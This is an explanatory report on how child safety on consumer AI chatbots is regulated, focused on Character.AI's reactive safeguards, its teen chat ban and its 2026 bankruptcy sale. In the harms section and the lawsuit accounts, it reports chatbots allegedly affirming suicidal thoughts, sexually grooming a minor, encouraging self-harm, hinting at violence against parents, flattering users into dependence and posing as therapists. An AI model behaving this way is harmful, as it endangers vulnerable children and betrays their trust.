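# Industry self-regulation and external oversight of child safety on consumer AI platforms

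## Chatbots, children and the forms oversight can take

Under industry self-regulation, companies that offer chatbots to the public write their own rules for protecting users under 18, check their own compliance and decide what to do when something goes wrong. Under external oversight, someone outside the company's control does at least one of those jobs. The subject became controversial in the United States in 2024, when families began suing chatbot companies, alleging that chatbots had contributed to their children's deaths. The companies responded with parental controls, age checks and, at Character.AI, an end to open-ended conversation for under-18s. Legislators also responded, most recently in California, where the governor signed a statute known as Adam's Law in September 2026. Much of the debate since has been about whether the companies' own measures would be enough without independent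 audits or legal standards.

### The platforms and the children who use them

A consumer AI platform is a website or app where the public can talk with an AI system. Most run on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text and composes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Very different products can use the same model.

ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is a general assistant that people use for tasks such as answering questions, homework and drafting, and the chatbot is largely the same for every user. Character.AI is a character platform, where users create personas with a name, a personality and a manner of speaking for other users to talk to. This makes supervision harder for the company than for OpenAI, because anyone can add a new character at any time and the company did not write it. Some services emphasize the relationship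 between user and chatbot even more. According to a presentation by Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, Nomi lets one user build several companions with their own backstories, and its long-term memory makes the relationship seem to deepen.

Children also encounter chatbots inside products they already use, such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* covers these integrations alongside general assistants and dedicated social platforms, because people seek companionship in all of them. Most terms of service set a minimum age of 13, and many providers rely mainly on the age users declare at sign-up.

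A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a social relationship with a user over many sessions. Its operator is the company that makes it available to the public. Both definitions are close to those in SB 243, a 2025 California statute quoted in *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The statute covers only systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and exempts customer-service bots, video game characters and a few other categories. Because the test is what a system can do, not what its maker intended, a general assistant that remembers its users and chats warmly with them may well meet it. Most of the worry is about open-ended chat, meaning free conversation with a chatbot rather than fixed stories, videos or menus.

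The newest national figures for the United States come from a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, which Common Sense Media published on 27 October 2026. The group's summary, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), reports that 65% had used AI in their free time, including 77% of teenagers. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had tried a chatbot or companion. The share rose from 36% at age 9 to 73% at 13, the age at which the most popular chatbots officially start allowing users. The interviews for this survey took place between 29 April and 11 May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026). A slightly earlier survey of 1,204 children in the same age range, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), found in March that 67% had used chatbots, including 58% of those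 aged 9 to 12. The March survey covered schoolwork as well as leisure, which probably explains the higher figure among younger children.

The best figures for particular products are a year old. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten of all the teenagers surveyed used them at least daily. ChatGPT was used by 59% and Character.AI by 9%. In households with incomes below $75,000, 14% of teenagers used Character.AI, twice the share in households with higher incomes. Weeks after the survey, Character.AI began closing open-ended chat to minors, so the 9% figure is out of date.

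Companion use is harder to measure. The widely repeated figure that 72% of American teenagers use AI companions comes from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* describes this as use "at least once". CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary from the California School Boards Association, puts daily users at 13%. The researchers defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) pointed out that they included ChatGPT and Claude, which were not built as companions. The 72% is higher than the 64% Faverio and Sidoti found using chatbots of any kind a few months later. The samples may have differed, but it is more likely that teenagers understood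 the two questions differently.

Surveys that ask narrower questions find much lower figures. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 16% of American teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) that 11% of 8-to-17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". In a study by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, 12% of students used AI for friendship or companionship. EconoTimes reports that the study covered 5,560 students at 21 American schools enrolled in the charity's programmes, not a representative sample. A tenth to a sixth therefore looks like a sounder estimate of how many young people use chatbots for companionship in the ordinary sense. Far more of the JED students, 57%, had turned to a chatbot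 when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed.

### The harms at issue

Sexual content is the most familiar concern. A chatbot may produce explicit material for a child or carry on a sexual role-play with one.

The most serious risk is that a chatbot encourages self-harm. It may affirm a child's suicidal thoughts instead of directing the child to help. Families suing Character.AI allege that its app led to their children's suicides or attempted suicides.

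A child is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they find it hard to stop relying on it for comfort, or when they withdraw from other people. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, can increase this dependence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites research in which users came to trust flattering chatbots more and want to use them more.

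Some chatbot characters present themselves as therapists or doctors. They may give a child advice that no qualified person has checked, and the child may take it for expert opinion.

Misuse of children's data concerns what an operator does with the things a child has confided to a chatbot. The operator may keep the conversations, train a model on them, or use them to target advertising.

Little is known about how often each of these happens. In the March 2026 survey, Common Sense Media asked 823 young chatbot users whether a chatbot had ever said or shown them something that "wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age", and 17% said yes. The answers reflect the children's own judgement and do not separate sexual material from anything else that struck them as wrong. Only a third of those who said yes had told a trusted adult, so a company or regulator that waits for parents to complain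 will miss most of what children notice. On dependence, 20% of the children who used AI, and 42% of the daily users, said that a month without it would be very or somewhat hard.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The JED researchers found that students who turned to AI when in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), Kayla Anderson, the charity's vice president of research, said the data could not show whether AI use was harming students or whether students already in distress were seeking it out. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina who took no part in the study, said preliminary data from other researchers pointed to both. Surveys of this sort justify concern about the products but do not measure how much harm a given safeguard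 would prevent.

### Who writes the rule, who checks, and what follows a breach

Regulating an industry involves three jobs: writing the rules, checking whether companies follow them, and deciding what happens, if anything, when a company doesn't. A different party can do each job, so an industry can regulate itself in some respects and be regulated by outsiders in others. Most disputes about chatbots and children are easier to understand once it is clear which job is in dispute.

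A voluntary measure is a single safeguard, such as a content filter, that no law, court order or binding agreement obliges a company to adopt or keep. Self-regulation is a set of rules that a company or an industry sets, checks and enforces for itself. In co-regulation, industry writes or runs the rules and a public authority approves or enforces them. A mandated standard is a safety requirement fixed by law or regulation, with a penalty for breach.

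Independent audits and liability are often listed alongside these arrangements, but they are not alternatives to them. In an independent audit, a qualified party with access to the system and no stake in the result examines it against a stated standard. An audit provides only the check, so a company can commission one voluntarily or a legislature can require one. Liability is legal responsibility for a wrong, which a court can enforce by awarding damages or ordering the company to change its conduct. The consequences usually come after someone has been harmed, and liability can exist even where no legislature has written a specific safety rule.

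| Form | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary measure | The company | The company, if anyone | No penalty for dropping it; perhaps bad publicity |
| Self-regulation | The company or an industry body | The same company or body | Whatever the company or body has chosen |
| Co-regulation | Industry, often with official approval | Industry, a public authority or both | Action by the public authority, where it has enforcement powers |
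| Mandated standard | A legislature or regulator | A regulator, an auditor, or nobody until someone sues | A legal penalty |
| Independent audit | Whoever set the standard | A qualified outsider | Nothing, unless a law or contract attaches a consequence |
| Liability | A legislature or the courts | A court, once someone brings a case | Damages or a court order |

Real arrangements are less tidy than the table. SB 243 requires an operator to maintain a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, and to publish details of that protocol, but leaves much of its content to the operator. The standard is mandated, but there is rather little provision for checking compliance. Operators must report specified information each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027, but the provisions that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy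 and Consumer Protection summarises include no audit. A person injured by a violation may sue to recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The bill that became Adam's Law sought to address that gap. Its 25 June 2026 version called for annual independent audits under rules written by the state's attorney general, who would receive the reports in confidence. It also added civil penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

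A mandated standard can also be mistaken for self-regulation when a company helps to draft it. Early in 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly introduced a California ballot measure on chatbots and children, which they later dropped after other child-safety groups criticised both its content and the way it had come about. Had voters passed it, the measure would have been a mandated standard even though OpenAI had helped to write the rules for its own product, because its force would have come from the voters and OpenAI could not have repealed it. People can object to a company helping to draft such a rule, as the critics did, without calling the result self-regulation.

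### A safeguard adopted days before the deadline

Suppose a statute will require operators, from 1 January, to remind children every three hours to take a break. An operator introduces the reminder on 28 December because the statute is about to take effect. For four days the reminder is still a voluntary measure, because the operator could switch it off and no regulator, court or parent could use the statute to object. On 1 January the same reminder becomes compliance with a mandated standard, although the code and the company's reasons have not changed.

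A safeguard is voluntary on a given date if no law, court order or binding agreement then obliges the company to adopt or keep it. The reminder could therefore still count as voluntary even if the company acted only because the law was coming. Defining "voluntary" by motive would make the word nearly useless, because companies in this field have mostly acted after a lawsuit, a press report or a bill, and hardly any safeguard would qualify. Outsiders also seldom know a company's motives, but they can look up its legal obligations.

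A single safeguard can be partly required and partly voluntary. SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours for users whom the operator *knows* to be minors. If an operator reminds children every hour, the extra reminders remain voluntary after 1 January, and the company may return to one every three hours whenever it likes. Reminders to users whom it merely suspects of being minors also go beyond the requirement.

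American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so an operator that advertises a reminder it has quietly removed may face a claim. But the claim is about the advertisement, and the operator can avoid future claims by correcting the advertisement without restoring the reminder. If a company instead promises a safeguard in a binding settlement with families suing it, the safeguard is no longer voluntary for as long as the agreement lasts, even if no statute mentions it.

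A company's motive for adopting a safeguard can help us guess whether it will keep it. If the company acted because of a pending lawsuit, it has less reason to keep the safeguard once the lawsuit ends. Even if it acted from conviction, it may later have owners who do not share that conviction. In either case, we cannot tell from the motive whether anyone could stop the company from removing the safeguard.

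In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would close open-ended chat to under-18s. K-12 Dive reported that several families' lawsuits were pending at the time, and the company itself cited questions from regulators and recent news reports. Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, called the decision a good start but added that "Silicon Valley doesn't get a gold star for finally doing the bare minimum". That may be fair as a comment on the company's motive, but the ban went well beyond the legal minimum. SB 243 requires operators to warn and remind children, restrain sexual content and have a protocol for self-harm, but it does not require them to turn children away. It therefore would not have prevented the company from letting them back in.

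## How Character.AI responded to pressure, 2024 to 2026

Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors a little over a year after it first publicised safety measures for them. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company was worth more than a billion dollars by March 2023 and that it told the public its platform was safe for anyone aged 13 or over. Harrison Dupré, who investigated the company for the news site Futurism, calls its approach to safety "deeply reactive". Every major announcement came soon after bad news for the company, which fits that description.

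| Date | What had just happened | What changed for minors | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | News of the first wrongful-death suit | Crisis pop-up, changes for under-18s, closer moderation of characters | Open-ended chat; parents saw nothing of it |
| 12 December 2024 | A second suit, by two Texas families | A separate model for teenagers; a promise of reports for parents | Open-ended chat |
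| 29 October 2025 | More suits, a federal inquiry, a Senate bill | A two-hour daily limit, then no open-ended chat from 25 November; new age checks | The adult product; teenagers' access to characters in other formats |
| 25 November 2025 | The ban taking effect | Stories, a form of interactive fiction | The same characters, still voiced by AI |

### The first suit and the first measures

On 23 October 2024, news broke that Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, had sued Character.AI over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son. Garcia alleged that the chatbots' exchanges with him amounted to grooming and sexual abuse, and that the platform had caused his death. Common Sense Media (2024) issued a statement the same day about the harm companion chatbots could do where "there are no guardrails". Character.AI posted its condolences on X that day, with a link to a list of new safety features.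 TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* noted that the list did not mention the case.

The most concrete feature was a pop-up that would direct people to a suicide hotline when they typed certain phrases. *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection* (Anderson, 2024) summarised the rest, which were changes for users under 18 and more active moderation of user-created characters. The company has also removed characters that broke its rules. Users then lose their conversations with those characters, according to Internet Matters, a British organisation that advises parents on online safety.

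This kind of pop-up is sensible, but because it reacts to the wording of a message, it suits a sudden crisis better than the pattern Garcia described, in which a boy grew attached to chatbots over months. Reporters at Futurism tested it on characters devoted to suicide and found that it rarely appeared. They found little change some weeks later, by which time the company had published another safety update, a "roadmap" in which it called safety its "north star".

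The October measures did not change the basic product. A 13-year-old could still talk freely with characters written by strangers, with no time limit, and parents had no way to see that it was happening.

### A separate model for teenagers

Character.AI made its next changes on 12 December 2024, days after two Texas families filed a second suit. The families accused the company of psychologically abusing two minors, aged 11 and 17, and alleged that a chatbot had encouraged one of them to harm himself and suggested that violence against his parents could be reasonable.

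In 2024, Character.AI introduced a separate language model for teenagers. The company said it wanted to "guide the model away from certain responses or interactions", as quoted in Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). In practice, these were mostly sexual and romantic, which is how TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* presented the change.

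Character.AI used classifiers as well as the model to protect users. A classifier is a separate program that reads text and decides whether it belongs to a forbidden category, such as sexual content, so the platform can block it. Character.AI's policy, as reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, describes the classifiers for under-18s as "additional and more conservative". A more conservative classifier blocks text on weaker evidence, so it stops more harmful replies but also more harmless ones. The policy also limited teenagers to a narrower set of the hundreds of millions of characters that users had made.

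All of this depended on the company knowing who was a teenager. As Character.AI prepared its later ban, Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, wrote in a guide that users simply entered their own date of birth. A 15-year-old who entered an adult birth date would have received the adult model and filters.

The company also promised more prominent reminders that characters are not real people, and a notice after an hour on the platform, which minors would have less freedom to change. Jerry Ruoti, the head of trust and safety, said reports for parents were in development, but Gülen (2024), in *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations*, observed that parents still could not see how their children used the app. The reports arrived in 2025 under the name Parental Insights, and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists them in its guide to the platform.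 The company had said they would cover the time a child spent and the characters the child liked best, so parents would still have to ask their children what the conversations were about.

The December changes addressed what a chatbot might say to a teenager but did much less about how attached the teenager might become to it. A character that avoided romance could still be a 14-year-old's closest confidant every evening for a year. To counter that attachment, the company offered an hourly notice, a disclaimer and, later, a report to parents.

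### From a looser filter to a ban

In April 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford Brainstorm, a mental health lab, recommended that nobody under 18 use AI companion apps. Nina Vasan, the lab's director, called for "preventive action rather than just reactive measures" in Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded*.

Character.AI did not take that advice at first. In June it appointed a new chief executive, Karandeep Anand. Duffy, who interviewed him for CNN the following month, reported that one of his aims was a "less overbearing" safety filter. Critics were accusing the company of having too few safeguards, but conservative filters also block a good deal of innocent fiction, which annoys adults who come to a site for role-play. An operator that can tell adults from children can relax the filter for adults and restrict children. Better age checks would have served Anand's plans for adults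 as well as the safety of minors, although the company did not give this as a reason for introducing them.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for minors by 25 November. It limited their use of the feature to two hours a day from the date of the announcement and planned to lower that limit in stages. To sort users by age, it would combine a system built in-house with tools from Persona, an identity-checking company. It also apologised to its teenage users for removing the feature, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

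The initial two-hour limit was probably mild for most teenagers. Character.AI's more than 6 million daily users spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes a day on the platform. Unless teenagers stayed far longer than adults, the limit would have affected only the heaviest users at first, and more teenagers as it fell. The company began the final phase, which cut the limit to zero, in the United States on 24 November and then extended it to other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*.

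The number of children who lost access is uncertain. The platform had about 20 million monthly users, and fewer than 10% of them, or fewer than about 2 million, said they were under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. State attorneys general later claimed a similar share, with minors holding 2.1 million of more than 21 million American accounts, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. If both figures rely on declared birth dates, they are too low.

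### The reasons the company gave

Character.AI's announcement referred to an "evolving landscape around AI and teens", as quoted in MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025). The company was more specific about regulators, who had asked what teenagers might encounter in chats and, as The Record reports, how open-ended chat in general might affect them. No content filter can resolve the second concern, because it is about the format itself, such as a child talking to a machine for hours.

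Anand presented the decision as a matter of principle and said it would stand regardless of any backlash from users. He told *The New York Times* that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment". Elsewhere he denied that the company was responding to specific safety concerns, and said the decision was "the right thing to do" while the long-term effects of talking to chatbots remained unknown. These statements are consistent with the references to regulators, since a company may act as a precaution after someone else has raised the question.

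The company claimed to be going further than its peers and hoped to set a precedent. The claim was fair on this one measure. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) compares it with Meta, which was then preparing controls that would let parents block their children from chatting with AI characters. Character.AI was removing the feature for every minor it could identify instead of leaving the choice to each family.

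Character.AI had reasons to act besides the families' pending suits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, was questioning seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, about how their chatbots affected children. California's governor had signed SB 243 earlier in October, and senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors in the week of the announcement. The law firm Morrison Foerster thought the timing suggested "something more pragmatic" than concern for safety.

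Even the families' lawyers disagreed about how much credit the company deserved. Matthew Bergman, who represents several of the families, said in 30 years of litigation he had not seen another company "take responsibility in this manner", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, which also represents plaintiffs, called the ban a good first step but objected that the company had not explained how it would check ages or protect users' privacy while doing so. Jain also worried about teenagers who had become dependent on a character and would lose it within weeks. Garcia said the age checks meant little unless the company was open about how they would work.

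Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, took the ban as evidence that self-regulation works. She compared it with the age ratings that the film and video-game industries apply to their own products, and called the ban a "powerful" example of a company setting its own boundaries. The comparison is imperfect because an industry-wide rating scheme binds a studio to an outside body, while Character.AI wrote, applied and policed its rule alone. Farley also acknowledged the role of outside pressure, and expected other companies to follow because of government probes and the public outcry over the lawsuits.

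### What the order of events can show about cause

Outside pressure almost certainly affected when Character.AI announced its safety features, since the company linked a list of them to its message of condolence. It is less clear whether pressure led the company to build them. Character.AI could hardly have built them on the day the first suit became public, and it said it had been investing in trust and safety for the previous six months, so some of the work may have predated the suit. That work could still have been a response to the boy's death earlier that year, or to a claim that the company's lawyers expected.

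Character.AI told Axios in December 2024 that it had developed its model for teenagers over the past month. If that is accurate, the work began after Garcia's suit and before the Texas suit, so the Texas suit could have influenced when the company announced the model but not its decision to build it.

Character.AI was under so many pressures by the time of the ban that their effects can't be separated. The Senate bill probably came too late to prompt a decision that required a new age-checking system, though the company may have known it was coming. The lawsuits, the FTC's questions, the California statute and the press reports had all been building for months, and any of them might have been enough. Pressure alone also doesn't explain why the company chose a ban, since OpenAI faced the same inquiry and lawsuits of its own but kept ChatGPT open to teenagers.

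One explanation for the difference is that Character.AI had less to lose from a ban, because few of its users said they were minors. Even so, the ban was more than an empty gesture, because the company was giving up a good deal of young people's attention. It described Generations Z and Alpha (roughly people born since the late 1990s, including today's teenagers) as the core of its audience. *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* also reports that Anand acknowledged people spent far less time on the features that would remain open to teenagers than they did in chat.

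Internal emails and board papers could resolve some of this. A trial might have made them public, but the company settled several of the families' suits in January 2026. Still, the safeguards came late. The ban took effect more than a year after Garcia sued and seven months after Common Sense Media recommended keeping minors off these apps.

### What teenagers got in place of chat

In October 2025 the company said it was working on a replacement for chat that would let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with characters. Futurism found the plan "a little hazy". Teenagers could still read their old conversations, but press accounts disagreed on whether they could still create characters.

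Character.AI launched Stories on 25 November, the day of the deadline. The company described it as "a guided way to create and explore fiction, in lieu of open-ended chat", in a post quoted in *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*. Each story is a series of illustrated scenes featuring the user's favourite characters. At fixed points, the user picks one of three choices, and the plot continues from there. Teenagers also kept access to a feed of other users' posts and an image generator called Imagine.

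Some young users were disappointed to lose chat but also said the company was right to remove it, because they or their friends had been using it too much.

The ban does not cover Stories because the company defined it by format, closing open-ended chat but not branching stories. Critics began objecting to this approach before Stories existed. Jain complained that the company was talking of opening other entertainment to minors without explaining what it meant, and argued that the changes left in place the design features that make people emotionally dependent. On that view, a teenager who is attached to a character can still meet it in a story, with the same name and personality. An AI system still writes the scenes, subject to the company's own filters.

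This objection is right about the rule, but Stories does seem much safer than chat. A teenager who can only choose among three options cannot confide in a character or ask it for advice about self-harm. The character cannot draw the teenager into a private conversation or send a message at midnight to resume one. Most of the danger that the families described in their lawsuits came from such exchanges. The remaining risks are unsuitable scenes and too many hours on the app, which are familiar from games and television. The more serious weakness is that nothing obliges the company to keep the format narrow, and letting users type their own replies would turn Stories back into chat.

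The ban also didn't cover character pages. Internet Matters found that under-18s could still open the pages of characters they were not allowed to talk to, including ones based on Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell, and read their opening messages. Some of these messages set up disturbing scenarios.

Character.AI used video to bring chat and entertainment closer together. In February 2026 it opened c.ai labs, a site for trying out new formats. One of the first was Streams, which generates videos and images (Ding, 2026, *Character.AI Launches c.ai Labs for AI Entertainment Experiments*). In July it released three drama series in short vertical episodes. Viewers could talk to the cast after each episode (Vivek, 2026, *Microdramas are booming, and Character.AI is turning it into a two-way obsession*). An adult could go straight from an episode into open-ended chat. Under the ban, a 15-year-old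 could watch the episode but should not have been able to enter the conversation, so the safeguard depended entirely on the company correctly identifying the viewer's age.

### The AI Safety Lab

Along with the ban, Character.AI said it would establish and fund an "AI Safety Lab", which it described as an independent non-profit. The lab was to develop safety techniques for AI entertainment and work with outside partners (Kim, 2025, *Character.AI Implements New Safety Measures for Teen Users*).

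As of early December 2026, the lab does not appear to have published any research, and no director or board is publicly known. It may never have got beyond the planning stage, or it may have done some work in private, but either way parents, regulators and other companies got nothing they could use.

Character.AI describes the lab as independent, but outsiders cannot assess that claim. A non-profit can be independent of the firm that funds it only if the firm cannot dismiss its board or veto its publications, and if the money is committed for long enough that an unwelcome finding does not end the work. Character.AI does not appear to have disclosed such terms. Given a single funder and no published guarantees, it is safer to assume that the lab would have depended on the company's goodwill.

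The lab's stated purpose was also limited to inventing safety techniques. It was not meant to audit Character.AI's own product, so the company would still have been checking its own compliance even if the lab had been busy and well funded.

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) answered users' likely questions about subscriptions, personal data and chats, but did not mention the lab or the rules for under-18s. If the company had promised the lab money in a binding contract, the lab could have claimed as a creditor. If the promise was only a blog announcement, the funding could stop and nobody would have grounds to object.

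### New models in 2026

Character.AI continued to develop its chat product for adults. On 28 September 2026 it released two new models, which it calls chat styles. PipSqueak 3 was for general role-play, and ShortSqueak gave brief replies, like text messages. The company said in *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026) that it designed ShortSqueak this way because users had asked for the feel of the site's early models.

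The company promised livelier replies, better recall of the conversation and fewer formatting errors. It did not mention safety filters or minors, so users could not tell from the announcement whether Anand's less overbearing filter had been introduced. Trusted users and community members had tested both models before release. They were presumably good judges of whether a character was fun to talk to, but that would not show whether it was safe.

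Most of what Character.AI disclosed about users' reactions consists of their requests, which a company launching a product has an incentive to present favourably. The company revealed more by keeping existing chats on whatever model the user had chosen and leaving the older PipSqueak 2 and Rawr available in a menu. It evidently expected some people to dislike a change in a familiar character's voice. Keeping the old models was considerate, but it has a drawback for safety. An improvement built into a new model, unlike a site-wide filter, would not reach a long-running conversation unless the user switched models, and attachment is likely to be strongest in those conversations.

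A new subscription at $4.99 a month offered extra memory for characters and fewer advertisements, while messages remained unlimited on every plan. The subscription bears out Jain's 2025 prediction that an age limit would not change the company's design incentives. Character.AI still earned money from features that make a chatbot a better companion over time, though now only from users it believed to be adults.

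The company was also moving further into pictures and video. *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026), published earlier in September, described it as "an entertainment platform built on fandom" and introduced the image models behind its new comics. Two weeks after releasing PipSqueak 3, the company filed for bankruptcy, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and put the platform up for sale.

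## Whether the safeguards survived Character.AI's bankruptcy sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after it banned open-ended chat for minors. By November, Colin Adams had replaced Karandeep Anand as chief executive, but a promise from either of them to keep the ban would not bind a new owner. The sale therefore tests how well a voluntary measure lasts when the company that adopted it changes owners.

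Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. The company may sell its assets if the judge approves, usually after an auction in which an opening bidder, called a stalking horse, sets a price for others to beat. The buyer can take the assets "free and clear" of claims against the seller, and Character.AI asked for a sale on those terms, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer would get the software that keeps minors out of chat but would have no duty to keep running it.

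### The company's finances

The chief executive said in a court declaration that computing cost about $10 million a month in 2025. The company's revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, enough to cover only about half of that cost, before salaries and legal fees. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy.

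Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), an article on an AI news site, reports that the company's filing cited high costs and potential litigation liabilities. The article attributes no loss to the ban on teenagers, so the bankruptcy isn't evidence that a company can't afford to exclude minors. The losses still matter for what happens next, because the buyer of an unprofitable business will be looking for revenue, and chat is the feature that held users' attention longest.

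### What the states asked of a buyer

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia sent the court a 28-page notice. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that they addressed it to potential buyers as well as the company. They counted more than 2.1 million minors' accounts, based on declared ages in company records up to 13 March 2025.

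Several of these states had been investigating Character.AI since the first wrongful-death suit in 2024. They tried to negotiate terms with the company but "could not reach agreement" before it went bankrupt. Only Kentucky had sued. Even a signed agreement might not have bound a buyer, which could have argued that it had not inherited the terms.

The states set nine conditions for a buyer. The buyer would need age assurance that did not rely on declared birth dates alone, restrictions on minors' open-ended chat, and safeguards for users in crisis. It would have to remove characters that claimed to be therapists, doctors or lawyers, and stop making misleading claims about safety or about whether characters were human. The states also wanted a privacy programme, advertising opt-outs that worked across a user's devices, and no model training on chats beyond what users and parents had validly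 agreed to. Every user was to have a chance to delete their data before the sale.

Character.AI already met some of these conditions, at least in part, but the states objected that its chat ban covered only users it correctly identified as minors and left out Stories. They also wrote that the ban "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser", so they wanted the terms of the sale to restrict minors' chat. The notice reserved the states' right to object later but did not add those restrictions to the terms, and buyers were free to ignore the conditions until a court imposed them.

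### A contract without the conditions

On 5 November the company filed a standard contract for prospective buyers of the app. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that it included none of the attorneys general's nine conditions on user data. Investigations by attorneys general also would not count as a material adverse effect, the contract's test for serious problems on the seller's side.

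The opening bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a Delaware company that had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it on 14 November. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities. In the contract signed two days later, Character.AI made formal statements to the buyer about users' consent, age assurance, minors and its dealings with attorneys general. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that those statements expire when the sale closes and that the buyer made no commitment about privacy or safety after that date.

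The contract was also conditional on the judge signing a sale order that let users' chats transfer without fresh consent, freed the buyer from liability for conversations that took place before closing, and imposed no duties the buyer had not accepted. A buyer can have ordinary commercial reasons for such terms, because few investors would buy a company if they had to take on liability for its past conduct. But the states were asking the court to attach new duties to the sale, and Smirks and Pangs had made the deal conditional on the court not doing so.

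### The dispute over a privacy ombudsman

A consumer privacy ombudsman is an independent expert who advises a bankruptcy court on how a sale would affect the people whose data is included. According to conference material from the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2015), a company can generally sell personal data without an ombudsman if its privacy policy does not prohibit the transfer, or if the buyer agrees to follow that policy. If the transfer would conflict with the policy, an ombudsman must be involved and the court must find that the sale breaks no other law.

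Much therefore depended on what Character.AI had told its users. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its policy already permitted the transfer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, disagreed and asked for an ombudsman on 27 October. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous" and quoted a Character.AI chatbot that had told a user it would share nothing without "explicit permission".

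The states backed the Trustee and later pointed to a sentence in the policy, quoted in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026): "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." A 14-year-old confiding in a chatbot could hardly be expected to reconcile that sentence with a right to transfer data along with the whole business, though a lawyer might.

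At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a release from Oregon's Department of Justice, reports that the court had ordered an appointment by 18 November. The US Trustee selected Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist, who was to report to the court before any assets changed hands. This external oversight was limited because Thomson could advise the judge but could not block the sale. Her remit was privacy, which largely excluded the question of whether a 15-year-old could talk to a character under the new owner.

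### From the second objection to the auction

On 20 November the states objected to the proposed sale itself. Their coalition now had 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia. They asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data from the sale. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the data on offer included IP addresses, location-related metadata and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. Under the agreement as it then stood, the buyer could use or pass on all of this data without keeping the existing privacy protections.

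The states also argued that the platform could not be sold without the safeguards that state law requires. This argument had a stronger legal basis than the requests they made in October, but it covered fewer safeguards. It could help them hold a buyer to the warnings and self-harm protocol in California's SB 243. It was much less help with the chat ban, which went further than that statute.

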